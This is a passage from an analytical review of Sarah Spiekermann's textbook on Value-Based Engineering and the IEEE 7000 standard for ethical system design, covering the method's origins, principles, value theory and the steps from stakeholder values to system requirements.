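# Sarah Spiekermann's "Value-Based Engineering: A Guide to Building Ethical Technology for Humanity"

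## What the book argues and whom it is for

Sarah Spiekermann's *Value-Based Engineering: A Guide to Building Ethical Technology for Humanity* (2023) is a textbook on designing software and other technical products around human values such as privacy, dignity and health. Spiekermann teaches a method, Value-Based Engineering (VBE), for finding the values a planned system affects and deriving the system's requirements from them. The book is also her guide to IEEE 7000, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for ethical system design. She co-initiated the standard and was vice-chair of the group that wrote it.

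De Gruyter published the book on 20 March 2023 in its textbook series. The main text has eight chapters and 183 pages. The first two chapters make the case for the method and set out ten principles, and the third explains what values are. The next three follow a project from its first concept through the search for values to the design. The book ends with a short chapter on record-keeping, an epilogue on innovation, and an appendix that works through the example of an app for rating teachers.

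The book is mainly for engineers and the managers who plan products with them, and it includes forms for project teams to fill in as they work from values down to features. Students are the other audience. Five chapters end with check questions, and Marie-Therese Sekwenz illustrated almost every page. Spiekermann took the idea for the illustrations from old illustrated psalters and thinks a skilled lecturer could teach the material from the figures alone. She lets others reuse them free of charge under a non-commercial licence. In *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, WU Vienna announced a German translation for 2025.

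The publisher claims that the book presents the first globally standardised method for building ethical IT and is the only available guide to complying with IEEE 7000.

Spiekermann has chaired the Institute for Information Systems and Society at Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna) since 2009. Before that she headed a research centre on internet economics in Berlin and worked as a consultant at A. T. Kearney and a marketing manager at Openwave Systems. She has also worked on privacy regulation and advised the European Commission and the OECD.

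### From a first textbook to a standard

The book grew out of a problem that Spiekermann had failed to solve in her earlier work. By 2014 she had taught system design for ten years and had found almost nothing in the standard textbooks about the social effects of software. The exception was Value Sensitive Design (VSD), a research tradition that Batya Friedman and others had developed since the late 1990s. Spiekermann's *Ethical IT Innovation* (2016) has chapters on freedom, trust, friendship and dignity, followed by an "ethical system development life cycle" that combines VSD with risk management and participatory design, in which stakeholders help shape the product. By her own later account, she still could not show how to get from a principle such as dignity to a concrete system feature in traceable steps.

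She thinks VSD has the same gap. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, credit VSD with more than 200 case studies but say it never produced a strict process that companies could follow. VSD researchers move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which leaves a design team considerable freedom. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that some teams would rather have a workflow in which each feature can be traced to the value behind it. This criticism comes from the developers of a competing method, which itself borrows from VSD, including its practice of analysing a value conceptually. In a short article, *Value-based Engineering*, Spiekermann (2020) explains that the name was chosen because "basing" a system on values is a much stronger claim than being "sensitive" to them.

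According to IEEE (2021), the standards project was approved on 30 June 2016. In *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), an article in Technology and Society, Spiekermann describes three phases of work. The group started from her textbook, surveyed its members and decided against a standard mainly about better AI or ethical algorithms, which would have narrowed its mission. Members wanted to solve what they called the "two-domain problem". Managers plan innovation in one process and engineers build in another, but both processes have to lead to one product roadmap (the company's plan of features) that includes ethical requirements alongside functional ones. Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017.

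Four subgroups then worked on the order of the processes, control over data, risk-based design and the ethical foundations. Case studies tested parts of the 2018 draft. The group spent the next two years revising the draft and answering more than a thousand comments from three ballots. Members argued about whether pursuing profit is compatible with ethics and how a global standard can respect human rights that not everyone shares. Spiekermann counts the project among the most painful things she has done. IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021 and published it that September.

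At some point, 154 experts took part, 34 of them as members of the working group. Seventy-seven people voted on publication, with 93% acceptance. That is wide agreement, but the voters were volunteers, and the list of them in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) includes Spiekermann, the group's chair Ali Hessami and several of their colleagues from the group. IEEE does not itself test whether the standards it issues are sound, so the vote is weak evidence that the method works.

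The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the text in November 2022 through a fast-track procedure, as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. IEEE lists its own version as active and offers the PDF for free. The working group has no active projects, so a revision does not seem to be under way, although a review is due within ten years under IEEE's rules.

Spiekermann states in a disclaimer that the book gives only her own view of how to put IEEE 7000 into practice, which qualifies the publisher's promise of a compliance guide. She does not speak for IEEE or the working group, and she marks the places where she thinks the standard recommends the wrong thing or defines a term badly. For example, in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* (2023), the pre-publication version of chapter 2, she departs from the standard by asking for a full impact assessment when especially sensitive values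 are at stake. The standard also includes a warning that using it cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the outcome depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who apply it.

### The argument

Spiekermann starts from the claim that systems carry values whether or not anyone plans them, and she criticizes the IT industry for treating its products as neutral. She gives the example of a food-delivery system, which a company can build so that couriers work alone, watched and controlled, or so that they manage their own time, keep their privacy and find some community. The technology is the same in both cases, and a design team that never thinks about couriers still determines how they will work. Another example is Facebook's "like" button, which the company meant as a way to give friends positive feedback. Its links to addiction and envy became clear only later.

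If values get into products anyway, it matters how firms plan those products. Spiekermann says most firms begin with functions and expected profit. In *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, Spiekermann (2021) describes technical departments that take up ethics only after an audit finds a security gap, a new law takes effect, or penalties and bad press threaten. Firms that work this way miss many harms, as student case studies at WU Vienna also suggest, and they miss benefits the technology could have brought.

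Spiekermann argues that values end up in a product only through a rigorous engineering process that covers data flows, testing, company policy and outside partners as well as the visible design. Good intentions are not enough, because an engineer cannot build from a public commitment to fairness alone, and the published value lists leave out much of what matters in a particular setting. Her last premise is that value work can be profitable, because noticing what people care about gives a firm an advantage over its competitors.

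Spiekermann's main illustration is the airport body scanner. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airports installed machines whose images exposed passengers' bodies, and for a while travellers seemed to have to give up privacy for security. Then the manufacturer L3 offered a scanner that showed staff a stick figure. Passengers still had to stand with their legs apart and their hands up, a posture she associates with criminal suspicion and a loss of dignity. At least one European competitor made a scanner that let people keep their hands down, and in 2021 she had the impression that European airports increasingly preferred it.

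This case is good evidence that values are built into machines. It also shows that engineers can resolve an apparent conflict between two values by changing the design, and that privacy and security were not the only values at stake.

The case gives less support to the claim about process. Spiekermann was already writing about L3's scanner in 2012, four years before she published even a rough sketch of VBE, and she does not report that either manufacturer followed a formal value method. Her argument for a process rests on what passengers cannot see, since a discreet screen image does little good if the airport sells the full pictures to data brokers or the scanner misses weapons. She cites a 2015 Politico report that US airport security had failed to find fake explosives and weapons in 96% of covert tests.

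Spiekermann's revenue figure deserves the most caution. She once calculated that L3 could probably make over a billion euros in Europe if every European airport bought two scanners. This is an estimate of the possible market, not based on actual sales, and she reports that the stick figure was not enough to win the European market. The example makes a competitive advantage plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

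### The ten principles

Chapter 2 turns the argument into ten commitments for an organisation:

1. **Ecosystem responsibility:** answer for partners' systems too, and avoid services you cannot control or inspect.
2. **Willingness to renounce investment:** actively consider not building a system if there are ethical grounds against it.
3. **Stakeholder inclusiveness:** plan openly with people who will use the system and people it will affect, critics included.
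4. **Moral philosophies:** use utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics to find the values at stake.
5. **Context sensitivity:** study the place and circumstances of use before turning to any ready-made value list.
6. **Respect for regional laws and international agreements:** follow their spirit in each market.
7. **Leadership engagement:** leaders support only values they would want to become universal and will endorse in person.
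8. **Transparency of the value mission:** publish an Ethical Policy Statement and keep a Value Register, the record linking values to requirements.
9. **Understanding values in depth:** add legal and expert knowledge to what stakeholders say about a value.
10. **Risk analysis:** derive system requirements by asking what could prevent each value from being realised.

Most of these describe how to run a project, but renouncing an investment can mean having no project at all. Spiekermann describes a university that wanted software to read applicants' motivation letters. Its project team sent a year's letters to an outside AI service, which returned scores for motivation and personality. The project lead did not know how the service calculated the scores, and found out only that its makers had trained it on Twitter data. Spiekermann argues that a responsible university would first see whether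 it could influence the algorithm, the training data and the quality checks. If it could not, it should give up the partnership and any further investment. To her knowledge, the university dropped the idea.

The principle requires a firm only to consider stopping. Elsewhere Spiekermann says that management should decide against a system whose harms outweigh its benefits, but people still have to weigh them, and a team can follow the procedure faithfully and still persuade itself to go ahead. Kathrin Bednar found in *Values*, a dissertation from the same research group, that student participants largely ignored the critical arguments they had just written when deciding on an investment.

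A firm that respects regional laws gives up some economies of scale. Spiekermann complains that a few winning platforms set the digital defaults for the whole Western world and designed them to protect their own margins. When a region then passes a law such as the EU's data protection regulation, those companies must either pay lawyers to resist it or rebuild systems that were never meant to vary, sometimes with separate data processing for one region. She wants them to plan for local expectations from the start and accept that their products will differ between markets. Her principle covers both regional laws and human rights agreements but doesn't rank them, which is a problem when a regional law is itself harmful, for instance because it requires surveillance. A firm caught between the two might have to resort to renunciation and leave the market.

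### Profit and cost

Spiekermann accepts profit itself but objects to the economist Milton Friedman's doctrine that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the law. She proposes "healthy profit" instead, a phrase she takes from Heinz Dürr, a former head of the German railways. Profit is healthy when it shows that a company can sustain its mission while paying reasonable wages to enough employees. This test is loose enough that a very profitable firm could pass it easily. Her stricter demand is that expected profit should not decide which values take priority in a system.

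She believes opinion is shifting toward her view, and cites the management scholar Michael Porter's call for companies to create "shared value". Executives who maximise profit at society's expense, she writes, no longer get away with it. She is more cautious in an endnote, where she says that influential business groups have dropped Friedman's doctrine on paper, though not widely in practice.

The epilogue contrasts "pure-will" with "real-value" innovation. Spiekermann uses "pure-will innovation" for product planning with a function-driven mindset, which in her research identified almost no drawbacks to a project. Real-value innovation is close to what she defends in *Value-based engineering v the Silicon Valley Zeitgeist* (2021), an essay for Social Europe. She asks why Europe should prepare for a science-fiction future of superintelligent machines that few people want, when software quality,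 online hatred and addiction need attention now. She wants innovators who can tell human and social value from monetary gain, and who build something good for its own sake instead of "stuff" for a stock-market flotation. The essay is a polemic, and she gives no evidence for her claim about what people want. Its practical advice, to forgo high risks taken in the name of abstract progress, repeats the second principle.

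Spiekermann grants that value-based engineering takes more time and money, and that a company may have to give up convenient suppliers. The obvious objection is that firms will not accept this. In one of her own case studies, the chief executive of a telemedicine start-up was not enthusiastic about facing his platform's possible harms, let alone spending money to avoid them.

The practical part of her reply is that firms should begin before the business model is fixed, because values are hard and costly to add later. Spiekermann and Winkler also maintain that the method leads to "more sustained investments", but they support this with the number of ideas and harms that participants found, and give no figures on returns. The rest of her reply is moral. She argues that humane technology is impossible without a radical change in how companies innovate, so anyone who wants it must accept the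 effort. An investor who does not already share that goal has little reason to accept this argument. Spiekermann also holds that ethical success cannot be measured precisely, which makes the commercial case even harder to prove. In the preface, she openly wonders whether anyone will care to use a method that takes more time and effort, and answers only that companies now have a clear one if they want it.

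## How the book defines values and finds them in a project

A team has to know what counts as a value before it can trace each feature back to one. Spiekermann draws on Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher who held that people recognise values through feeling. In Scheler's "material value ethics", anything around us can bear value, including other people, nature and technology. The book develops this into a three-layer account of values.

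### Three layers of value

Spiekermann's favourite example is a location-tracking app that innovation management students at WU Vienna examined for a fashion shop with elderly customers. One group visited the shop, which was sprawling and crammed with goods, and learned that help was the best thing such an app could offer.

| Layer | Meaning | Shop app | Secure system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core value | A value central to this system and desired for its own sake | Helpfulness | Security |
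| Value quality | A concrete way in which the system serves or undermines the core value | Quick access to staff | Confidentiality |
| Value disposition | A feature that enables or inhibits a value | A big green help button that uses the customer's location | Encryption |

A core value usually has several qualities. Spiekermann says the app could also show customers where they are relative to the goods they want and the quickest way to reach them. Qualities can also be negative. The head of a Viennese telemedicine start-up wanted every patient to have equal access to good specialists, whatever their means. Excluding people without a computer would undermine that equality, as would doctors taking less care with uninsured patients. One possible disposition was to leave a patient's insurance status off the doctor's screen.

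Engineers control only the dispositions. Spiekermann insists that they cannot build security "into" a system. They can encrypt its data, and a person who understands the system may then appreciate its confidentiality. This distinction stops a team from thinking that it has delivered a value once it has shipped a feature, such as a help button that no one responds to.

### Are values more than preferences?

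Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, give practical reasons for starting from values instead of rights, norms or needs. Human rights leave out some things that matter in a machine, such as beauty and human control. Politicians can abuse norms, for instance by making total transparency normal so they can watch citizens. Many users do not feel a need for privacy, even where experts think it important.

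*Value-Based Engineering* also makes the much stronger claim that values are given a priori, like the principles of geometry, and resemble what Plato called "ideas". On this view, privacy keeps its value even if a chief executive thinks it is outdated, and customers can still feel drawn to it and repelled by its violation.

The example does not prove that much. Someone who thinks values are only preferences can also say that an executive who ignores what customers care about is wrong about the customers. The comparison with geometry is also doubtful, because mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, and two people who feel differently about privacy have no similar method. Even members of the standard's working group read Scheler differently. Barford (2021), in *Material Value Ethics in a Model Process for Values-Based Design*, denies that values exist apart from the world as Platonic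 forms. In Barford's view, people feel values in persons, relationships and things, and their culture and experience affect what they feel, but everyone draws on the same realm of values.

A reader who rejects this realism can keep most of the method, because the three layers still connect a feature to its effect and the effect to something people care about. But that reader will find it harder to explain how a whole group of stakeholders could overlook a value or rank it too low. Scheler explains this by holding that the value exists whether or not they feel it. A team that doesn't accept his view would need some other authority, such as human rights law or the judgement of well-informed people.

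### Phase 1: sketching the system and its setting

Before looking for values, the team must establish what it plans to build and where people will use it. It starts with a product idea and a rough "concept of operation", or with the existing service if the firm is revising one. The team draws the system's components, users, data flows and links to other systems in box diagrams or something similar.

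Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate this with the telemedicine start-up. Patients would speak by video to a general practitioner, who would make a first diagnosis, write prescriptions and sick notes, and recommend a specialist whom other doctors rated highly. For each flow of data, the team records whom the data describe, who receives them and what the people concerned expect. Patients would expect the company to keep their health data confidential and free of commercial interests. Drawing the data flows already exposed an ethical problem, because specialists might expect the same for the ratings from their colleagues, which the company might want to exploit commercially.

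The team should also visit the place of use, or imagine it in detail if they can't visit. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a household robot with a strict rule to tell the truth. If its owners are hiding a dissident from an oppressive regime, the robot will tell the police at the door about the dissident. Engineers would miss this danger if they considered only the usual context factors, such as the user's location and the people nearby.

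Some engineers object that their technology is too general for this exercise, since the same computer vision software might recognise tumours or guide military drones. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that the analysis should start, at the latest, when someone trains the system for a known industry or applies it there. This is reasonable for the firm that adapts the software, but it leaves the original developer with little to do until then. Spiekermann and Winkler also admit that describing contexts takes a lot of time. They accept that nobody can foresee every use, so they want firms to repeat the exercise after launch.

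### Responsibility for partners

Few firms run a whole service themselves. The start-up planned to use an outside video provider and store health data in the cloud. If hackers broke into the cloud, patients would blame the start-up, even if its own systems were secure. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want the ethical analysis to include at least every direct partner, especially those that handle personal data.

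The analysis covers how much control the firm has. Partners should share the firm's objectives and name people responsible for them, or run their part under joint management. In practice, the test is whether the firm can access the parts of the partner's system that its own service relies on. The start-up had trouble with this because standard cloud services give customers little influence, so it had to look for an unusually open provider.

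Spiekermann extends this responsibility to what partners do with data after finishing their job. She imagines Peter, who runs a webshop selling intimate toys and has a credit card company process his customers' payments. She cites the activist Wolfie Christl, who reported in 2017 that Visa had provided data on 14 billion purchases to the data broker Oracle. To protect his customers' privacy, Peter has to know whether his payment partner does something similar.

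Under Spiekermann's reading of IEEE 7000, the university that sent applicants' letters to an outside AI service would have needed a say in the algorithm, the training data and the quality checks, control over how the system's logic changes over time, and enough transparency about its conclusions. If any of these five conditions is not met, the university should not use the service. Taken literally, this rules out most ready-made AI services, since a large provider is unlikely to give one customer a say in its training data. Spiekermann and Winkler partly accept this consequence and say that a firm without reliable partners may have to build the component itself, which would be a lot to ask of an admissions office.

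The five conditions also leave out a simpler check. Without access to the provider, staff could have read a sample of letters and compared their own judgements with the scores. Spiekermann thinks the Twitter training data probably made the scores "senseless noise". This is plausible, but the university had no process for testing it.

### Stakeholders and feasibility

Spiekermann thinks accurate scores would not have been enough. She also asks how applicants would feel about a machine reading letters they had written with care. Some might find it neutral and fair, while others might take it as a lack of interest in them. The applicants are direct stakeholders. The education ministry and the professors who will teach the applicants are indirect stakeholders, because the system affects them even though they don't use it.

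The 20 stakeholders identified in the telemedicine project included students who might want a sick note on exam day and young doctors not yet well known enough to earn a good rating. Spiekermann and Winkler also count future generations, animals and places with sacred meaning as possible indirect stakeholders. They want representatives from every region where a firm will launch its system. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they ask for a discussion in which everyone can take part equally, question claims and speak freely.

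Firms often avoid their critics. Spiekermann thinks that if a team feels uneasy about discussing its idea with them, it may have something to hide. Barford thinks many projects have a more innocent explanation, which is that the firm may need to keep its plans secret from competitors. Barford suggests inviting advocates for stakeholder groups under a confidentiality agreement, or writing "personas", which are descriptions of typical stakeholders and their values. Advocates can still object to the product, but personas only cover objections their writers have thought of, so a firm that relies on them loses much of the benefit of including stakeholders.

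The team also considers whether the system is legally, socially and environmentally feasible. By the end of the phase, the team should have a description of the system and where it is likely to be used, a map of the data flows, a judgement of how much control the team has over its partners, a list of stakeholders and a first set of ethical problems.

### Phase 2: asking about values

The project team and stakeholder representatives now search for values with the help of a Value Lead, a new profession in the standard. Value Leads need to know moral philosophy and Scheler, and to understand both system development and the technical details of values such as privacy. Barford notes that Scheler's ethics is not well known in the English-speaking world, so candidates may be scarce. The Value Lead guides the discussion and mediates between engineers and managers, but is not "the person in charge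 of ethics", because everyone on the project shares that responsibility.

The participants answer three questions, which Spiekermann and Winkler draw from three moral theories:

- **Utilitarianism:** Which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- **Virtue ethics:** How would its use at scale affect the character of the people concerned in the long term?
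- **Duty ethics:** Which of the personal maxims or values at stake are so important that the team wants to preserve them in society?

In the telemedicine case, thinking about virtue drew attention to how ratings might affect doctors. Colleagues who rank each other could become competitive, greedy or dishonest. Patients might become dishonest too, if a video call made it easy to lie to get a sick note.

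The analysis assumes use at scale because many harms appear only when a system has many users or dominates its market. Research at Spiekermann's institute suggests that people think more carefully about a system's effects when they imagine it as a future monopoly. The assumption also helps a start-up with no customers avoid thinking that its product is too small to matter.

IEEE 7000 recommends a fourth question where the local culture has its own ethical or spiritual tradition. In Spiekermann's version, the team asks which kinds of conduct the system should encourage or prevent in light of that tradition. This responds to the objection that the other three questions all come from Western philosophy. Spiekermann and Winkler add that other cultures have concepts close to virtue, such as the *junzi*, the exemplary person of Confucian ethics, and that every culture has duties it values. They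 are right that people can answer the questions in their own terms. But a team still has to decide who speaks for a tradition, and a religious authority may give a very different answer from a dissenting member of the same community.

### Do the theories give the answers moral authority?

Critics first raised this problem about VSD. Spiekermann and Winkler complain that VSD practitioners often considered only benefits and harms, and so ended up applying a form of utilitarianism. They cite Noëmi Manders-Huits, who recommended in 2011 that designers choose specific ethical theories and apply them conscientiously. Spiekermann and Winkler require three theories, which they hope will ensure that the values people find are "ethically guided".

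Adding theories may not be enough. Steven Umbrello's dissertation *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018) argues that VSD lacks sufficient grounds for determining moral values, and that deontology (duty ethics) and utilitarianism cannot supply those grounds. On this view, their rules work in clear cases but fail in ambiguous ones, including those new technologies create. Umbrello would rely more on moral imagination, which includes considering possible actions and how they look from other moral traditions.

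VBE avoids part of this criticism because it uses the theories to find values, not as rules. Barford explains that they give participants points of view from which to look, and that the ranking comes later. Picturing what a product would do to everyone's character is itself an exercise in moral imagination.

But using ethical theories as prompts does not make the answers morally right. Utilitarianism is supposed to weigh consequences, and VBE uses it only to collect them. Kant wanted to test whether a person could will a maxim as a universal law, and some maxims fail that test. The VBE question only records which maxims people hold dear, so a participant could sincerely answer that the state should be able to watch everyone. The questions are valuable because they widen the search, but the moral justification for an answer has to come from Scheler's realism, from a fair discussion among those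 affected, or from the later checks against law and human rights.

### Grouping the answers

The answers are loose remarks, often hundreds of them. One participant in a telemedicine project wondered whether patients would lie on video to get a quick sick note, and whether the service encouraged a lack of accountability. The Value Lead identified accountability, which the participant had named, and honesty, which the remark only implied. To reduce such guesswork, Spiekermann and Winkler ask participants to always name the value they care about.

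The Value Lead then looks for core values. In the project, several participants mentioned security, anonymity and control over health data, and the Value Lead treated all of these as qualities of one core value, privacy. The project team counted how often each value came up and made the most frequent ones core. Naming, refining and grouping the material took several days and produced 14 core values.

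Counting favours whichever group has the most participants. Spiekermann and Winkler recognise that it can also let a common worry hide a rarer but more essential one. They tell Value Leads to trust their own judgement over the count when the two conflict, and then to ask the stakeholders whether anything is missing or wrong. This gives one person a great deal of influence over the system's purpose, even if that person is not formally in charge of ethics.

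The definition of a core value doesn't settle the matter either. Spiekermann defines core values as desirable for their own sake, but Barford expects efficiency to be a core value in most systems, although it is only a means to other ends. Helpfulness is a borderline case. Spiekermann and Winkler call it a "rather practical value", and a customer may want help only as a means of finding a coat.

### The case against starting from lists

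Spiekermann objects to starting from a published list of values, even though it would save a team much of this work. She argues that the lists are too short and that they "prime" people to see the listed values and miss others. She often refers to Anna Jobin and colleagues' comparison of 84 such lists, in which the most common values were transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, accountability and privacy. She also compares how two voice assistants replied in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian Yandex assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. The choice between compassion and toughness could influence children who grow up with such a device, and neither value is on the usual lists.

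Her military example is less convincing. She saw a large project apply the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI to a military jet and struggle to find any privacy or well-being issues, because a pilot in battle is not concerned with them. But people on the ground are indirect stakeholders, and their well-being is at risk. By the standards of Spiekermann's own method, the question about well-being was a good one, and the team erred by considering only the pilot.

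She does not name the project, but a European fighter programme, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), had a similar experience with both approaches. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* describes an attempt to answer the list's 131 questions for some of the programme's planned uses of AI. At another FCAS Forum meeting, whose minutes are also titled *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility*, participants heard reasons why IEEE 7000 might not fully apply to the aircraft either. Military systems may be hard to fit into any civilian framework.

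The main evidence for priming comes from the fashion shop example. One group of students had a value list among its aids and named privacy as the app's most important ethical challenge. The other group had no list, went to the shop and talked to the elderly customers. These students learned about helpfulness and found that privacy became secondary to customers who got real help in return for their location data.

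This was a small classroom exercise. The successful group had no list, but it had also met the customers, which could explain the whole result. To separate the two effects, Spiekermann would have needed a group that visited the shop with a list and another that stayed away without one. Both groups may also have been right, since one named privacy as the greatest challenge and the other named help as the greatest benefit. Spiekermann and Winkler argue elsewhere that users have difficulty grasping abstract values such as privacy, which is a reason not to treat the customers' indifference as conclusive.

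The exercise supports visiting the people who will use a product. The case for banning lists at the start is weaker. VBE's own questions also prime people, since a question about character will make them think of vices.

Spiekermann would keep the lists. She calls their contents "hygiene factors", basic qualities such as safety and privacy that every engineer should know how to provide. In her view, they keep a system on the market at a reasonable cost but don't make it particularly ethical. She mainly objects to the order in which teams work. A team should first finish its own search for values, then consult existing guidelines when it ranks what it found. In the fashion shop, consulting them could put privacy back above helpfulness.

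## How values are ranked and turned into system requirements

A team usually finishes its search for values with ten or more core values. Some of these call for conflicting product designs, and few firms have the resources to pursue them all equally, so someone has to rank them.

### Who decides the order

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values, and their order later sets the priorities for development. Spiekermann and Winkler quote seven criteria from IEEE 7000 for them to consider:

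1. The stakeholders think the system will benefit society and do no needless harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people only as a means to an end.
3. Its leaders can answer for the ranking by their own personal maxims.
4. The ranking respects any ethical principles the organisation has already announced.
5. The organisation can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
6. The system does as little damage to the environment as possible.
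7. The organisation has taken existing ethical guidelines into account.

Spiekermann applies Kant's rule against using people to a firm that automates a process. Profit has to rank below other values if the firm only wants profit and treats the workers it lays off as a means of production, but it may rank higher if the firm clearly wants to make the workers' jobs easier. Many firms will have both motives, though, and managers can easily present a cost-cutting project as a way to help staff.

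The ranking can change what a firm builds. In the telemedicine project, Spiekermann and Winkler rearranged all 14 groups of values on a table with the chief executive. They recommended putting knowledge first. General practitioners and specialists would then have used the platform to help each other with difficult diagnoses, which would have required sharing patient data on a highly secure system. The chief executive chose equality instead, followed by trustworthiness and accuracy. His version was a lean help desk that would pass patients quickly to a specialist and store as little of their data as possible.

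Both plans could probably have met the seven criteria, so he still had to make the main decision himself. Spiekermann and Winkler also say executives should not settle the ranking by "brute force" or without the true consent of stakeholder representatives. Their account of the meeting mentions no patients or doctors.

Leaders have to endorse the result personally. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the standard works best when top managers take part and assume responsibility for the product. Spiekermann and Winkler also want them to sign. They expect people to act more responsibly when their names are at stake, and think a team should reconsider any decision that nobody is willing to sign. They contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to find out who had decided to build the software that misled emissions tests. A signature makes it easier to find the person responsible, but the ranking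 may still be wrong, since an executive may sincerely hold a bad maxim.

### Where the law comes in

In the fashion shop, elderly customers cared more about getting help than about the privacy of their location data. In a 2021 article in German, Spiekermann writes that a comparison with law and human rights agreements ensures that privacy ranks above help. A year later, Spiekermann and Winkler write only that privacy might rank first, or at least high enough for the app to meet such outside expectations from the start.

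The later version is more plausible. Data protection law limits what the shop may do with location data, but it doesn't require privacy to be the app's main purpose. Helpfulness can remain the reason for building it, as long as the app respects privacy.

Spiekermann keeps value lists out of the search for values but brings them in at this step, through the organisation's own principles and existing guidelines. The standard also has an annex of typical ethical values. Because the lists are used only after the search, they can raise the rank of a value such as privacy without keeping people from noticing others, such as helpfulness.

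It is less clear what should happen if the stakeholders missed a listed value, since ranking only reorders the values already identified. Spiekermann and Winkler say companies should not decide entirely for themselves which values count, so a careful team would also check the lists for gaps.

How much weight the law should carry is also unclear. Spiekermann treats the seven criteria as equally important, but Spiekermann and Winkler call law and human rights the "outermost boundary" for what a company may do. If they are a boundary, a team has to apply them first and rank what remains by the other criteria, rather than weigh them against its business mission.

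### Ranking without trade-offs

Although VBE ranks core values, Spiekermann and Winkler say it does not trade them off against each other. They mean partly that a low-ranked value stays in the project, and the team should still build for every value quality, in order of priority. Better engineering can also remove a conflict between values, as the airport scanner's stick figure did.

They also rely on Scheler's view that values have a natural order and that ethical behaviour therefore consists of choosing higher values over lower ones. In Spiekermann and Winkler's summary, a value is higher if it lasts longer, goes deeper, is harder to divide, depends less on the thing that bears it and has more worth in itself. Value Sensitive Design, by contrast, tries to balance conflicting values.

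Spiekermann gives the example of a database of recommended specialists that makes referrals more efficient but may erode respect among doctors. She argues that respect ranks higher because people can ask what efficiency is good for but would not ask this about respect.

Efficiency is easy to rank because it is mostly a means to other things. Knowledge and equality are harder to rank against each other, since both are worth having for their own sake and Scheler's criteria do not obviously favour either. Spiekermann and Winkler recommended that the start-up prioritise knowledge because it would win support among doctors and benefit rural areas.

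Some conflicts also remain even with good design. Suppose the shop could give better help by keeping a record of each customer's movements. The team could shorten the record or make it optional, but it can't both keep and delete the same data. It will favor the higher-ranked value and someone will lose something, whether or not the team calls it a trade-off. Writing down the loss would be more honest and would let the firm look for a better solution later.

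### Completing what stakeholders said

People notice that a value matters to them without knowing everything it involves. VBE therefore includes a "conceptual analysis", in which the team uses law, philosophy and expert knowledge to complete the list of a core value's qualities. In the telemedicine project, stakeholders wanted control, security and anonymity. Experts would add the quality of the health data, patients' access to their data, the right to move it to another provider and a legitimate basis for any further use. The team often takes the wording of these additions from the law.

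In Spiekermann's account, the team analyses in detail only the values it has already prioritised. This saves work, but leaders rank and endorse a value such as privacy before anyone has told them everything it includes. A team could address this by returning to the ranking if the analysis reveals a much larger obligation than the leaders expected.

Privacy is also an unusually favourable example, because lawyers and engineers have spent decades defining it. A team that looks up helpfulness will find much less material. Conceptual analysis is probably more useful for the well-known values on the published lists than for the unusual ones that VBE is meant to discover.

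### From informed consent to a system requirement

The team next turns each value quality into at least one Ethical Value Requirement (EVR), a statement of what the organisation or system must do to realise that quality. An EVR is concrete enough for engineers to ask what might go wrong, though they can't program it yet. Anything that could stop the system from fulfilling the EVR is a "threat", and a measure against the threat is a "control".

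Spiekermann and Winkler use informed consent as their example of an EVR but give no threat or control for it. The table continues their example with invented steps for the shop app.

| Step | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy | Published example |
| Value quality | Informed consent | Published example |
| EVR | Users can consent "in an easy and informed way", with information that is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople" | Published example |
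| Threat | A customer who urgently wants help agrees to a long legal text without reading it | Illustration |
| Control | The app explains its use of location data in two plain sentences when the customer first presses the help button | Illustration |
| System requirement | The app collects no location data until the customer agrees, and the buttons for "yes" and "no" are the same size | Illustration |
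| Value Register | 1 Privacy; 1.1 Informed consent; 1.1.1 the EVR, with its threat, control, system requirement and a test: nine in ten elderly testers can explain what the app does with their location | Illustration |

Spiekermann and Winkler call the technical requirement a control, so the table separates two levels of detail that they treat as one. The numbering lets an engineer trace the two buttons back to privacy, or start from privacy and check whether anyone has built something for it.

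The test matters because words such as "easy" are vague enough to allow excuses. Where possible, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend adding measurable thresholds that the firm can later use to test or certify the system. As a warning, they cite how many European companies handle consent. Some hide the information in long legal texts, and others cover half the screen with a form that stays until the user agrees.

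The EVR published in 2022 requires consent to be easy but doesn't cover refusal, so a firm could meet it while making the option to refuse almost impossible to find. Two earlier articles include that option. Spiekermann and Winkler's 2020 version requires truly voluntary consent and an easily accessible way to decline, and Spiekermann's 2021 version includes a simple option to forbid all processing that isn't strictly necessary. A team that copied only the 2022 sentence into its register would lose an important part of informed consent, and the numbering would not reveal the omission.

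### Staff and policies

Code alone can't satisfy every EVR. Spiekermann and Winkler want the shop to hire enough staff to answer calls from the help button. The telemedicine start-up needed specialists who would treat poor patients at an affordable price, because otherwise its database would have recommended doctors those patients could not see. None of the five EVRs that Spiekermann and Winkler derived from equality was technical.

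The management of a company that makes a voice assistant may decide not to resell users' data, which requires no new software. Spiekermann calls such measures "organisational engineering". Even a clear consent screen depends on managers who are willing to be open about what the company does.

This organisational work is the first of three routes from an EVR to a finished product. It needs no special analysis, but managers must accept tasks they might prefer to leave to the technical department. Beyond the one-time cost of a help button, for example, the company must pay staff every month to answer requests.

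### Ordinary and high-risk design

For most technical EVRs, the team takes the standard route, a simple analysis of threats and controls, as in the consent example. The team then adds the resulting requirements to the functional ones on the product roadmap. Spiekermann and Winkler hope that thinking of values as "being-at-risk" will make developers more careful.

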